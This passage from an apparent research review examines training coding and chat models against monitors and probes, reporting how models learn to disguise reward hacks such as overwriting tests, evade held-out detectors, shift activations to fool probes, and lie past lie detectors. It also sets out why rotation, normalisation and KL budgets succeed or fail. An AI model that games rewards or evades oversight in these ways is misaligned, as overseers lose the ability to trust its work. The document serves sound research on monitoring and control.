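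The developer needs to know both how far the first detector's score is likely to move and β, how much the second detector's score moves with it, because a large β doesn't by itself mean a lot of damage. If the strong monitor's average score falls by 0.05 and β is 1, the held-out detector's score also falls by 0.05. If the weak monitor's score falls by 0.6 and β is 0.11, the held-out detector's score falls by 0.066, which is slightly more.

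Part of the difference between strong and weak monitors may simply reflect how noisy they are. Take the simple model in which each detector's score is the true misconduct V plus an error. If all hacks involve the same amount of misconduct, only the errors vary. When the errors have correlation ρ and standard deviations τ₁ and τ₂, the slope from the first detector to the second is

β = ρ·τ₂/τ₁

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the weak monitor's errors is twice that of the strong monitor's. Then β is 1 from strong to weak and 0.25 from weak to strong, although ρ is the same in both directions.

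This also suggests an easy test, since a developer can measure the errors on existing hacks before training. If the model were right, those measurements would predict how evasion carries over, but nobody has established that they do. The Aether researchers did not study this kind of overlap, though they think it may be related to what they measured and may help predict it.

The slopes from the strong monitor are also the least certain. Few hacks got past it, and those that looked less suspicious often scored 0.9 instead of 1.0. The slopes are therefore based on very small changes. If they also held for very large ones, a model trained to fool the strong monitor completely would sometimes fool all six detectors.

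Slopes for the average score of hacks tended to be higher than slopes for d′. If that pattern is real, a held-out detector is more likely to start scoring hacks lower than to lose its ability to separate them from honest work. A developer could then keep using the detector with a new threshold. The researchers are unsure how seriously to take this result.

### Honest work that looks suspicious

One run shows how a held-out detector can get worse without any hack escaping it. The researchers trained the model against the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output, and held out the other five detectors. The model began to fill both honest solutions and hacks with insistent praise for its own code.

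The weak monitors stopped detecting hacks altogether, and their average score for hacks fell to about zero. The strong monitor that read both reasoning and output still gave hacks high scores, but it began to give honest solutions high scores too. Its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which corresponds to a drop in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes could no longer distinguish hacks from honest solutions at all, because they gave high scores to everything the model wrote.

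We can roughly estimate the practical effect of this by assuming that the strong monitor's scores are normally distributed with a fixed spread, that the scores of hacks stay the same, and that d′ falls only because honest work scores higher.

| Strong monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96% | 2% |
| After training, old threshold | 96% | 67% |
| After training, threshold reset for 2% false positives | 21% | 2% |

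If the developer kept the old threshold, the strong monitor would flag most of the model's work, and the developer would probably investigate. The monitor would be nearly useless for separating good attempts from bad ones, but it would not give false reassurance as the weak monitors would, since they flagged almost nothing. If the developer assumed the strong monitor had merely become oversensitive and raised its threshold, they would miss about four fifths of the hacks.

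A held-out detector that still raises an alarm is safer than one that no longer does, but it can lead to a bad decision. A developer relying on it would reject an honest model that had picked up the same habit of praising its code. After enough such rejections, the developer might reasonably stop trusting the detector, even when it was right.

### Judges from different companies

The Aether experiment used one starting model and one environment. The researchers trained the model a few dozen times but split the runs across several detectors and penalty settings, so each comparison is based on few runs and has wide uncertainty intervals. They advise against putting much confidence in any single number.

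More recent evidence confirms that evasion can carry over between LLM monitors, and suggests that the problem is not confined to weak ones. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems, where it could cheat by overwriting the tests that scored it. The model worked without a chain of thought, so the monitors judged only its output. In three runs, the reward included a penalty from a much larger judge, Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues then had three other judges, which had played no part in the training, assess the results:

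| Judge | Role | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Trained against | 43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34% | 19–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30% | 12–48% |

The held-out judges came from three other companies, yet their accuracy fell 70–79% as much as that of the judge used in the reward. This fits with research that found models from different companies make many of the same mistakes on ordinary judging tasks.

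Some of the fall in accuracy may reflect more frequent hacking, since these figures do not separate recall from the hack rate. All the judges also had the same prompt, which may have given them the same weaknesses. Wong and colleagues say stronger judges or better prompts might have avoided the problem.

Wong and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how much accuracy it would keep. All four judges did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but when the researchers trained against each in turn, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. In the Aether experiment, the stronger monitor was both more accurate at the start and harder to evade, so that experiment could not separate the effect of initial accuracy from that of general capability. Wong and colleagues' result suggests that capability matters even when initial accuracy is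 similar, though they tested only four judges.

### Probes on the trained model

A developer monitoring a deployed model would normally run a probe on that model's own activations, which training can change directly. Wong and colleagues ran their probe this way during training, and note that many earlier experiments used a frozen copy of the model. In the runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned to write hacks that the probe would have missed even at the start of training. Later, when hacking was already common, its internal representations also shifted, so that the same text got a lower score. Scores from a probe on a frozen copy can reflect only the first change, so the Aether results may underestimate how much training against one probe can damage another.

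*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) reports that language models can learn to evade some kinds of activation detector but have much more difficulty with others.

The most encouraging evidence about probes comes from researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), they used probes as the only alignment signal for three models, with a limit on how far each model could drift from its original behaviour. Models trained against frozen probes quickly evaded them and remained harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probes, the models became less harmful or more honest. The researchers then fitted new linear probes from scratch to see whether the concept was still detectable:

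| Model and concept | AUROC before training | AUROC after training against a linear probe | AUROC after training against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A simple linear probe could still find the concept even after the model had been trained against non-linear probes. This is good evidence that training on a model's internals doesn't necessarily make them unreadable.

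However, it does not show that a new probe would catch the trained model's own misconduct. The researchers fitted and tested the new probes on labelled examples from the same collections they had used for the training probes. The AUROC therefore measures whether the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, or between honest and dishonest text, when it processes those examples. A model might still represent that difference but write its own hacks in a way that the probe scores as innocent, as happened with the text in the Aether experiment. The new probes are also very similar to those used in training, and their success is not evidence about LLM monitors.

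### Predicting which detectors will suffer

Before their experiment, the Aether researchers could not have predicted whether training against an LLM monitor would make probes better or worse. They conclude that a developer who trains against LLM monitors and checks with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine but will sometimes be badly misled. They recommend having a specific reason, from experiments or theory, to expect that a held-out detector will still work after training.

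*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who split the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. They predict that training will make the reasoning harder to monitor if the two parts conflict, meaning that the model can earn one only at the expense of the other. They predict no effect if the parts are unrelated and an improvement if they support each other. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did reduce monitorability.

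Feedback spillover complicates this, because a penalty on the output can change the reasoning even when the reward has no separate term for reasoning. In the script task, the model needed to read the stored answer to earn the task reward, but lost reward for saying so. A developer could look for similar conflicts before training by asking whether a model would have to mention something penalised to explain how it did the task.

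Statistical prediction may also help identify which activation monitors will degrade when a model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests this using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of damage is exactly right and 0 if it is no better than chance. The predictor scored 0.72 on new types of update, compared with 0.58 for the best simple method based on past averages. On a new model, the improvement was only from 0.64 to 0.67, and the study included just two models.

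A developer could use such a predictor to decide which held-out probes to recheck first. But these results concern model updates in general, and the predictor might fail when training specifically rewards a model for lowering a detector's score.

A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed a larger and more direct test. Researchers would take every misalignment detection method they can run on AuditingBench, a benchmark for such methods, and train a model against one of them. They would measure how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at catching the remaining misbehaviour. Repeating this for each method would produce a table showing which methods get worse when a model is trained against each of the others.

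Testing every pair of detectors would be manageable for a single model and environment, because each training run tests all the held-out detectors at once. With ten detectors, five runs for each and five control runs, 55 runs would cover all 90 pairs of a trained-against and a held-out detector. Each additional model, environment or penalty setting would multiply the number of runs. The Aether researchers therefore think it impractical to test every pair a developer might use, and hope to find rules that predict the result from what each detector reads.

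They are also considering measuring how often a given held-out detector, used at the end of training, would fail to catch a model that hacks. This would be more practical than the change in d′ because a developer could use the figure directly. A fall in d′ from 3.75 to 3 might not change the decision about a model that hacks in half its attempts, while a smaller fall could matter a great deal if the detector was only just good enough to begin with.

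## Rotating detectors and building new ones

A developer with several detectors could keep changing which one affects the reward, hoping the model never trains against any of them long enough to learn to fool it. If the model learns to fool them anyway, the developer could build new ones.

### Three ways to take turns

Suppose the coding model's developer has five detectors, puts A, B, C and D in a pool for training, and holds out E.

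One option is to draw one of the four detectors at random, with equal probability, for each batch. The model attempts a set of exercises, and the chosen detector scores every attempt. The scores enter the reward R_task − λP, which the training program uses to update the weights. All four detectors soon shape the model, since the chance that a particular one is still unused after ten batches is only about 6%.

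The developer could instead train in phases, against A for a few hundred steps, then against B, C and D in turn, before returning to A. During the first phase, the model has not yet been trained against B, C or D, so they can help show whether it is only learning to fool A. Each loses that role when its own phase begins. After one full cycle, E is the only detector the model has not been trained against.

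Under permanent retirement, the developer trains against A for one phase and never puts it in the reward again. The developer then does the same with B, C and D, after which they have to stop or build new detectors. This is a simple way to cap training against each detector, but it uses them up quickly, and later phases no longer penalise a hack that only A can catch.

Once a detector has been used in training, it is no longer held out, however long ago that was, because the model may keep what it learned. If A flags a hack after training against it has stopped, the developer should still investigate, but a low score from A may only reflect the earlier training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* calls being held out "easier claimed than guaranteed", and even E, the only held-out detector, may get worse as a side effect of training on the others.

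### A random choice trains against the average

Drawing detectors at random changes less than one might expect. Let P_j be detector j's suspicion score and k the number of detectors in the pool. If the draw does not depend on the attempts, the expected policy gradient is

(1/k)·Σ_j E[(R_task − λP_j)·∇log π] = E[(R_task − λP̄)·∇log π]

Here π is the probability that the model writes a given attempt, and P̄ is the average of all k suspicion scores. The two sides are equal because the policy gradient is linear in the reward. On average, the developer therefore trains the model against the whole pool, as if every detector had scored every attempt. The draw takes less computation than running all the detectors and makes the updates noisier, but it does not make the pool harder to fool.

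Suppose A always catches a certain hack, while B, C and D always miss it. With λ = 1, the average penalty for the hack is 0.25, which leaves an average reward of 0.75. If the model solves 60% of problems honestly, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, so training favours the hack even though A always catches it.

Making detectors' errors random would be more useful than rotating the detectors at random. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real probes and LLM judges of equal or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving what the model learned about programming. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy flags every hack with probability 0.7, however the model writes it, so the model gains nothing by disguising the hack. With rotation, the chance of a flag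 still depends on the disguise, and a disguise that fools all the detectors will work whichever one is in use.

### Where normalisation breaks the equality

Many training programs rescale the reward before using it. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method Wong and colleagues used, compares several attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the attempts' average reward from each reward and, with the normalisation Wong and colleagues chose, divides the result by the standard deviation. The equality above survives the subtraction but not the division, because the standard deviation depends on which detector scored the attempts.

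The difference can be large. Suppose half the attempts at a problem are honest successes and half are hacks. A catches all the hacks and has no suspicion of honest work. B and C miss the hacks and give honest work a score of 0.1, perhaps because it is longer. With λ = 1, the rewards are:

| Detector for the batch | Honest reward | Hack reward | Hack minus average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
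|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | +0.05 | +1 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | +0.05 | +1 |
| Mean of the three batches | | | −0.13 | +0.33 |
| All three detectors averaged in every batch | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.13 | −1 |

Without the division by the standard deviation, random turns and an average penalty discourage hacking by the same amount. With the division, random turns encourage hacking, because B and C each score hacks slightly better, and each of these small differences counts as much as the much worse score from A. The example is deliberately extreme, and the distortion is smaller when other attempts in the group fail and earn nothing, because the standard deviations are then closer together. But a developer who rotates detectors under GRPO should still check for this distortion or average the scores before normalising. Optimisers that clip or rescale each update also make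 the effects of random turns and an average penalty only approximately equal.

### Why long phases can be worse

The equality also assumes that the weights barely change between draws. In long phases they change a great deal, which can favour the model.

Suppose there are two detectors, A and B, and two disguises, one that fools only A and one that fools only B. The model again solves 60% of problems honestly. If the detectors alternate at random, each disguise gets an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for honest work. In a long phase against A, however, the disguise that fools A gets a reward of 1. The model may learn that disguise, then switch to the other when B takes over, and so hack in both phases.

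This requires phases long enough for the model to find each disguise. A resting detector would catch the current disguise, so the developer has reason to run the whole pool at the end of each phase. But if the developer changes the schedule whenever a resting detector raises an alarm, that detector also influences training.

### The one direct comparison

There is very little direct evidence on rotation. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Jan Wehner and Mario Fritz compared three ways of using ten linear probes while fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on toxic internet comments. They added the suspicion score to the loss and differentiated through the probes, which they kept frozen. The share of toxic responses was 22% before training and 40% after training without a probe penalty. The table gives the share after training with each method.

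| λ | Average of ten probes | Random probe for each batch | Probes in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 38% | 37% |
| 10 | 42% | 39% | 36% |
| 100 | 39% | 41% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 39% | 34% |
| Mean | 38.75% | 39.25% | 34.75% |

The random choice and the average gave almost the same result, as the equality predicts. The fixed order did better, and Wehner and Fritz adopted it for their other fine-tuning runs. But each figure comes from a single run tested on 100 prompts, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points and the 4-point advantage could easily be chance. Making the penalty a thousand times larger also had no clear effect on toxicity in any column, so the probes may have had little influence under any schedule.

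Wehner and Fritz did not report how well probes could still detect toxicity after each schedule. There appears to be no published test of whether rotation reduces concealment.

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models, which score how good an answer is, and measured its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy was 74.7% with a reward model picked at random for each batch, 75.0% with a fixed order, 73.7% with the four scores averaged, and 74.9% with the single best reward model. Rotation therefore did not hurt performance, but the experiment did not measure concealment. Training used only which of two answers scored higher, not by how much, so the equality between random turns and averaging did not apply.

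Their own method did better, at 76.3%, by learning which reward model to use for each batch. It favoured reward models whose preferences the language model learned most easily. Applied to detectors, that rule might favour the detector that is easiest for the model to satisfy, which could also be the easiest to fool.

### Earlier work on reward models

Researchers met the same problem when training models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Eventually the answers get worse even though the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

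Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the five rewards by taking the mean, the lowest, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. They point out that the mean does not stop the language model from exploiting one faulty reward model that gives far too high a reward. When they chose the best of many sampled answers and a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, the mean led to overoptimisation and the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

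For detectors, the lowest reward corresponds to the highest suspicion. The penalty for the hack that only A catches would then be 1 instead of 0.25, and honest work would earn a higher reward than the hack. The drawbacks are that every detector has to score every attempt and that false alarms add up. Four detectors that each independently flag 2% of honest work would together flag almost 8%.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was less optimistic about ensembles. The team pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on answers from a model trained to maximise the score from one of them. Reward models built on the same pretrained model were also more likely to share errors, so an ensemble built on five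 different pretrained models worked better than one built on a single pretrained model.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem, because averaging does not remove errors that every member shares. Training for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, and training for helpfulness produced assistants that overused formulaic answers. The results look worse than those of Coste and colleagues partly because the preferences came from people, whereas Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model to simulate human judgements.

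Eisenstein and colleagues also describe an early use of a held-out reward model by Bai and colleagues in 2022. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data, then trained a language model against one and evaluated it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. The gap may have understated the overoptimisation, because both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data.

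In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the language model again. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round.

Two of their choices mattered most. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels. Restarting the language model from its original weights each round was more reliable than continuing from the last version, because a model that had already overoptimised was hard to recover. Averaging the old and new reward models was not significantly better than using the newest alone, though combining them helped more when the reward models were larger.

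If detectors behave similarly, a developer who builds a new one should usually restart the model too, and should keep the labelled hacks from earlier rounds even after retiring the detectors trained on them. But a new detector trained on all the old cases will resemble its predecessors, which reduces variety. The developer could use the accumulated cases for the training pool and collect separate ones for E. However, Wolf and colleagues had a reliable simulated judge to label every new answer, and developers looking for concealed misconduct have nothing comparable.

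### What a new probe needs

The developer may want a new probe for the reward or only for checking. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments, models evaded frozen probes but behaved better when researchers kept updating the probes during training. However, every updated probe used in the reward becomes one of the training detectors, so the developer still needs a separate detector for the check.

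To build a new probe, the developer needs fresh attempts from the current model, labelled by what the code actually did. As training makes hacks rarer, the developer needs more attempts to collect enough of them. If 2% of attempts are hacks, it takes about 20,000 attempts to get 200 hacks for fitting and 200 for testing. At 0.2%, it takes about 200,000.

Using an existing detector to label the training data would save effort but pass its blind spots on to the new detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts after penalised training, the existing detector flagged 30 of 300 hacks and 14 honest attempts. A probe trained on those flags would learn from 270 hacks labelled as honest, and about a third of the attempts labelled as hacks would be honest.

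Labelled cases from an earlier run may not be good enough either. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on attempts from three runs without a monitor, then trained models against this probe. When they repeated the same three runs with the exercises in the same order, the model did not hack or shift its activations to evade the probe. With seven new random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the exercises, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the model was learning to evade it in a way that its behaviour did not reveal. The probe's score for the same text was 0.32 lower than with the original model's activations, about as large a fall as the 0.24 for a probe built from unrelated data.

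### Held-out and retrained probes compared

Wehner and Fritz also tested whether developers need to hold probes out at all if they can retrain them. Besides fine-tuning, they used preference training, in which the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and either a probe or a text classifier picked the least and most toxic. The model then learned to prefer the first over the second. After training, they measured two probes they had held out and two new ones:

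| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

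In the fine-tuning runs, the probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but retrained probes worked about as well as they did without a penalty. Wehner and Fritz conclude that developers who can retrain their probes gain little from holding some out.

The preference results are more surprising, because training on probes preserved detection better than training on the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to tell the preferred response from the rejected one encourages it to keep the features that probes use. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes scored only responses the original model wrote before any training, so the model could not try new ways to evade detection and be rewarded for them, as it could in reinforcement learning.

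The labels may explain part of the classifier's poor result. The researchers used the same text classifier to label responses as toxic or non-toxic, both when they fitted the probes and when they tested them. In the first row, the model had learned to produce responses that this classifier rated non-toxic, so some toxic responses may have been mislabelled. A probe that correctly detected them would have been scored as wrong.

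These results come from one run per condition on a model with a billion parameters, and toxicity is easy to see in a model's output. Wehner and Fritz say they cannot tell whether preference training on probes removed toxic reasoning or only toxic responses. Their case against held-out probes also depends on having labels for retraining, which developers lack for deception. Researchers have also trained models to escape even probes built after that training (*Neural Chameleons*, 2025).

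### Frozen and refitted probes

A retrained probe can also fail when the model has hidden nothing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite.

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the model's prescribed answer are always the same. A probe fitted only on these conversations may learn to read either one, and its accuracy on them cannot show which. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer scores below 0.5 as a truth detector, even if the truth is easy to find in the activations.

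Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of the system prompt, without changing its weights. He fitted a new probe for each version and compared it with one frozen probe, which he had fitted under a different reference prompt:

| Probe | AUROC with rivals, range over 14 prompts | AUROC for the prompt with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted for each prompt | 0.080–1.000 | 0.080 |
| Frozen | 0.875–1.000 | 0.986 |

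For the prompt in the last column, both probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies and then scored the same conversations with rivals. A researcher with only the refitted probe could have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

A developer could make the same mistake with code by fitting a probe to recognise correct functions using only honest attempts. In those attempts, correct functions nearly always pass the visible test too, so the probe may learn to recognise passing the test instead. It would then wrongly rate a hardcoded function as correct because it passes the test, even though the model had done nothing to evade the probe.

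Sometimes a newly fitted probe does better than a frozen one. Jayabahu also froze probes from the game and applied them to a version where Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. On a model trained by reinforcement learning, the frozen probes' AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both scores before interpreting any difference as a change in the model.

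He also recommends fitting probes on honest and deceptive conversations together, so that the true bit and the prescribed answer no longer always agree. For a Gemma model that had learned to always lie to rivals, a probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006, and one fitted on both kinds reached 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the mixture may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the bit outright, which made it easier to find than most facts a model might lie about. Fitting on both kinds also requires labelled lies, which a developer who has never caught the model lying does not have.

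## Limiting how hard a model is trained against a detector

Rotation changes which detector a model is trained against at a given moment, but a developer can also limit how much it is trained against any one detector in total. Early training tends to remove obvious misconduct, while later training increasingly rewards disguise, as it did after about 400 steps in Anwar and colleagues' coding environment. An optimisation budget should end training before that happens. Developers can set the budget in several units, which limit quite different things.

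### Penalty size, steps and flagged examples

The penalty size λ limits how much reward the detector can take away from one attempt, but not how many attempts the detector scores. If λ is small, the reward from hacking may outweigh the penalty.

Under GRPO, a small penalty weight λ may not keep the pressure to evade the detector weak. Suppose every attempt at a problem is a hack that passes the visible test, half with a suspicion score of 0.8 and half with 0.9. Their rewards differ by only 0.1λ, but after GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, the better-disguised hacks get +1 and the others get −1, whatever λ is. Once hacking is common, a small penalty can therefore train the model to disguise its hacks as strongly as a large one.

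Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution. When penalties were light or infrequent, the model still learned to hack and did not need to evade the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, but in runs with probes they also tended to shift the model's internal representations more. At the heaviest setting, with a penalty proportional to the suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with a model that passed the probe but gave only wrong answers.

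A developer can reduce the need for a heavy penalty by making the problems easier to solve honestly. Wong and colleagues trained models without a monitor on two sets of problems. When the model could solve 20% of the problems at the start, all runs ended in hacking. On an easier set, where it could solve 49%, 60% of runs did.

A cap on gradient steps, the individual updates to the weights, limits how long a model is trained against a detector. But one step at a high learning rate can change the weights as much as ten at a low one, so the cap does little to limit the total change unless the developer also fixes the learning rate and batch size.

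If the developer caps the number of examples used in training, it would be better to count every attempt the detector scores than only the flagged ones. A count of flagged examples leaves out the hacks that the detector misses, which keep their full reward and become more common.

### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

In best-of-n selection, the model makes n attempts and the developer keeps the one with the best score, which here means the lowest suspicion. KL divergence measures how far this moves the outputs from those of the original model. If an output x has probability Q(x) under the original model and P(x) after selection or training, then

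KL = Σ P(x)·ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

The unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the developer can calculate the divergence exactly. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score worse than a given output. That output beats n − 1 others with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as common. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs, where ln u averages −1/n, gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

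With n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. The formula assumes that no two outputs get the same score. Monitors that give whole-number scores produce many ties, which make the actual divergence smaller.

Capping n also guarantees that no output becomes more than n times as common. If one attempt in 10,000 is a hack that fools the detector, at most 0.16% of the attempts selected from groups of 16 will be such hacks. But if the developer then trains the model on the selected attempts, this limit applies only to the training data, and the trained model may hack more often.

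### Where further optimisation stops helping

The historical basis for these budgets is work on reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true reward as optimisation against an imperfect score continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. With d = √KL, the change in true reward followed

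best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the slope β in the Aether experiment. Roughly, α describes how much the true reward rises at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors undo that gain.

For best-of-n, the derivative of R is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/2β, where R is α²/4β. The gain disappears completely at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats:

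| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Stopping early loses little of the possible gain. Choosing the best of 16 attempts gives 90% of it, with less than half the KL divergence at the peak. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and half that distance gives 85% of the gain. But this peak is hard to locate because it depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β is 2 and the developer estimates 2.2, the estimated KL divergence at the peak will be 49% too high. The same relative error with best-of-n makes it 21% too high.

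Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget set for one method cannot be reused for the other. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding a KL penalty affected the true reward in the same way as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

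*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted these methods well too, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula.

More recent work adds a rule for how the budget should depend on data, which Gao and colleagues had looked for without finding a clean one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that if developers train a reward model on M comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

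√min{ln M, K}

Once K passes roughly ln M, further optimisation does not help and may do harm. More data raises this limit slowly, since going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases ln M from 6.9 to 11.5 and the largest possible gain by only 29%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule accounted for 97–99% of the variation in results. Aouad and colleagues tested it only on preferences, but a similar rule probably holds for detectors, so a probe built from a few hundred labelled hacks would justify only a small amount of optimisation.

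Gao and colleagues also calculated what happens when the distance d is covered in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, the final true reward increases by βd ln k. This favours training a little against each of several new detectors over training a lot against one. In practice the benefit may run out quickly, since most methods that Wolf and colleagues tried gained little after the third round.

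All these results describe models that do not deliberately manipulate the score. Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to do so and warned that the trends may no longer hold once models can.

### What decided between honesty and evasion

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from FAR.AI, tested a KL limit in a setting much closer to the one developers face. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant could either answer truthfully or contradict information in its prompt. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

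They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained Llama-3.1-8B against it using GRPO. In other runs they used DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model cannot try new lies and see which ones succeed.

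The training method mattered as well as the detector's recall, as three of the trained models show:

| Training method | Recall of the detector | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector's recall fell, instead of jumping as it did with GRPO, and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

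KL regularisation determined how often the model lied when the detector was mediocre. In GRPO runs with a recall of about 68%, about 90% of answers contained undetected lies when the KL coefficient was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as the coefficient rose. With a recall of 91%, the coefficient mattered much less, probably because the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to reward them.

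The KL penalty helped here because it kept the model close to a mostly honest reference model. If the reference model lied, the penalty would help preserve the lying. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a trusted, honest reference model, along with a recall above 90%, training methods that limit exploration, and a held-out monitor. They doubt such strong regularisation is practical for frontier models, because developers are training reasoning models with ever smaller KL coefficients.

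The experiment also used only one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters. When Cundy and Gleave replaced the reward model with a more powerful one, lying generally increased at the same recall, so the thresholds may be less favourable for more capable systems.

### Penalising or dropping flagged attempts

A developer can also weaken the pressure by dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. *Steering RL Training* compares the two methods in the test-overwriting environment that Wong and colleagues later used. Without intervention, the trained model cheated in 79% of its answers.

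With perfect labels, penalising hacks kept the hacking rate at about zero, while dropping them from training left a rate of 0.9%. The dropped hacks could not contribute to an update, but some correct solutions also overwrote the test function, and training continued to reward those. The model therefore overwrote the function more often, which led to some real hacks.

The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across all levels of accuracy, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that dropped flagged attempts and one run that penalised them. In one of the four, the monitor flagged more than half the attempts, so each hack it missed had much more weight among those that remained. If 3% of attempts are missed hacks and the developer drops half the batch, the missed hacks make up 6% of the rest. But dropping flagged attempts preserved slightly more programming ability, by 2.3 percentage points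 at the same monitor accuracy, because false alarms removed honest work without penalising it.

These comparisons used only three runs per condition. Wong and colleagues used ten, and found that when the monitor is a probe, dropping attempts fully prevented the shift in internal representations that penalties caused. The model still found hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. Dropping attempts brought no benefit with LLM judges. A developer who wants the model's internals to stay readable may therefore prefer dropping, but should expect more hacks to get through.

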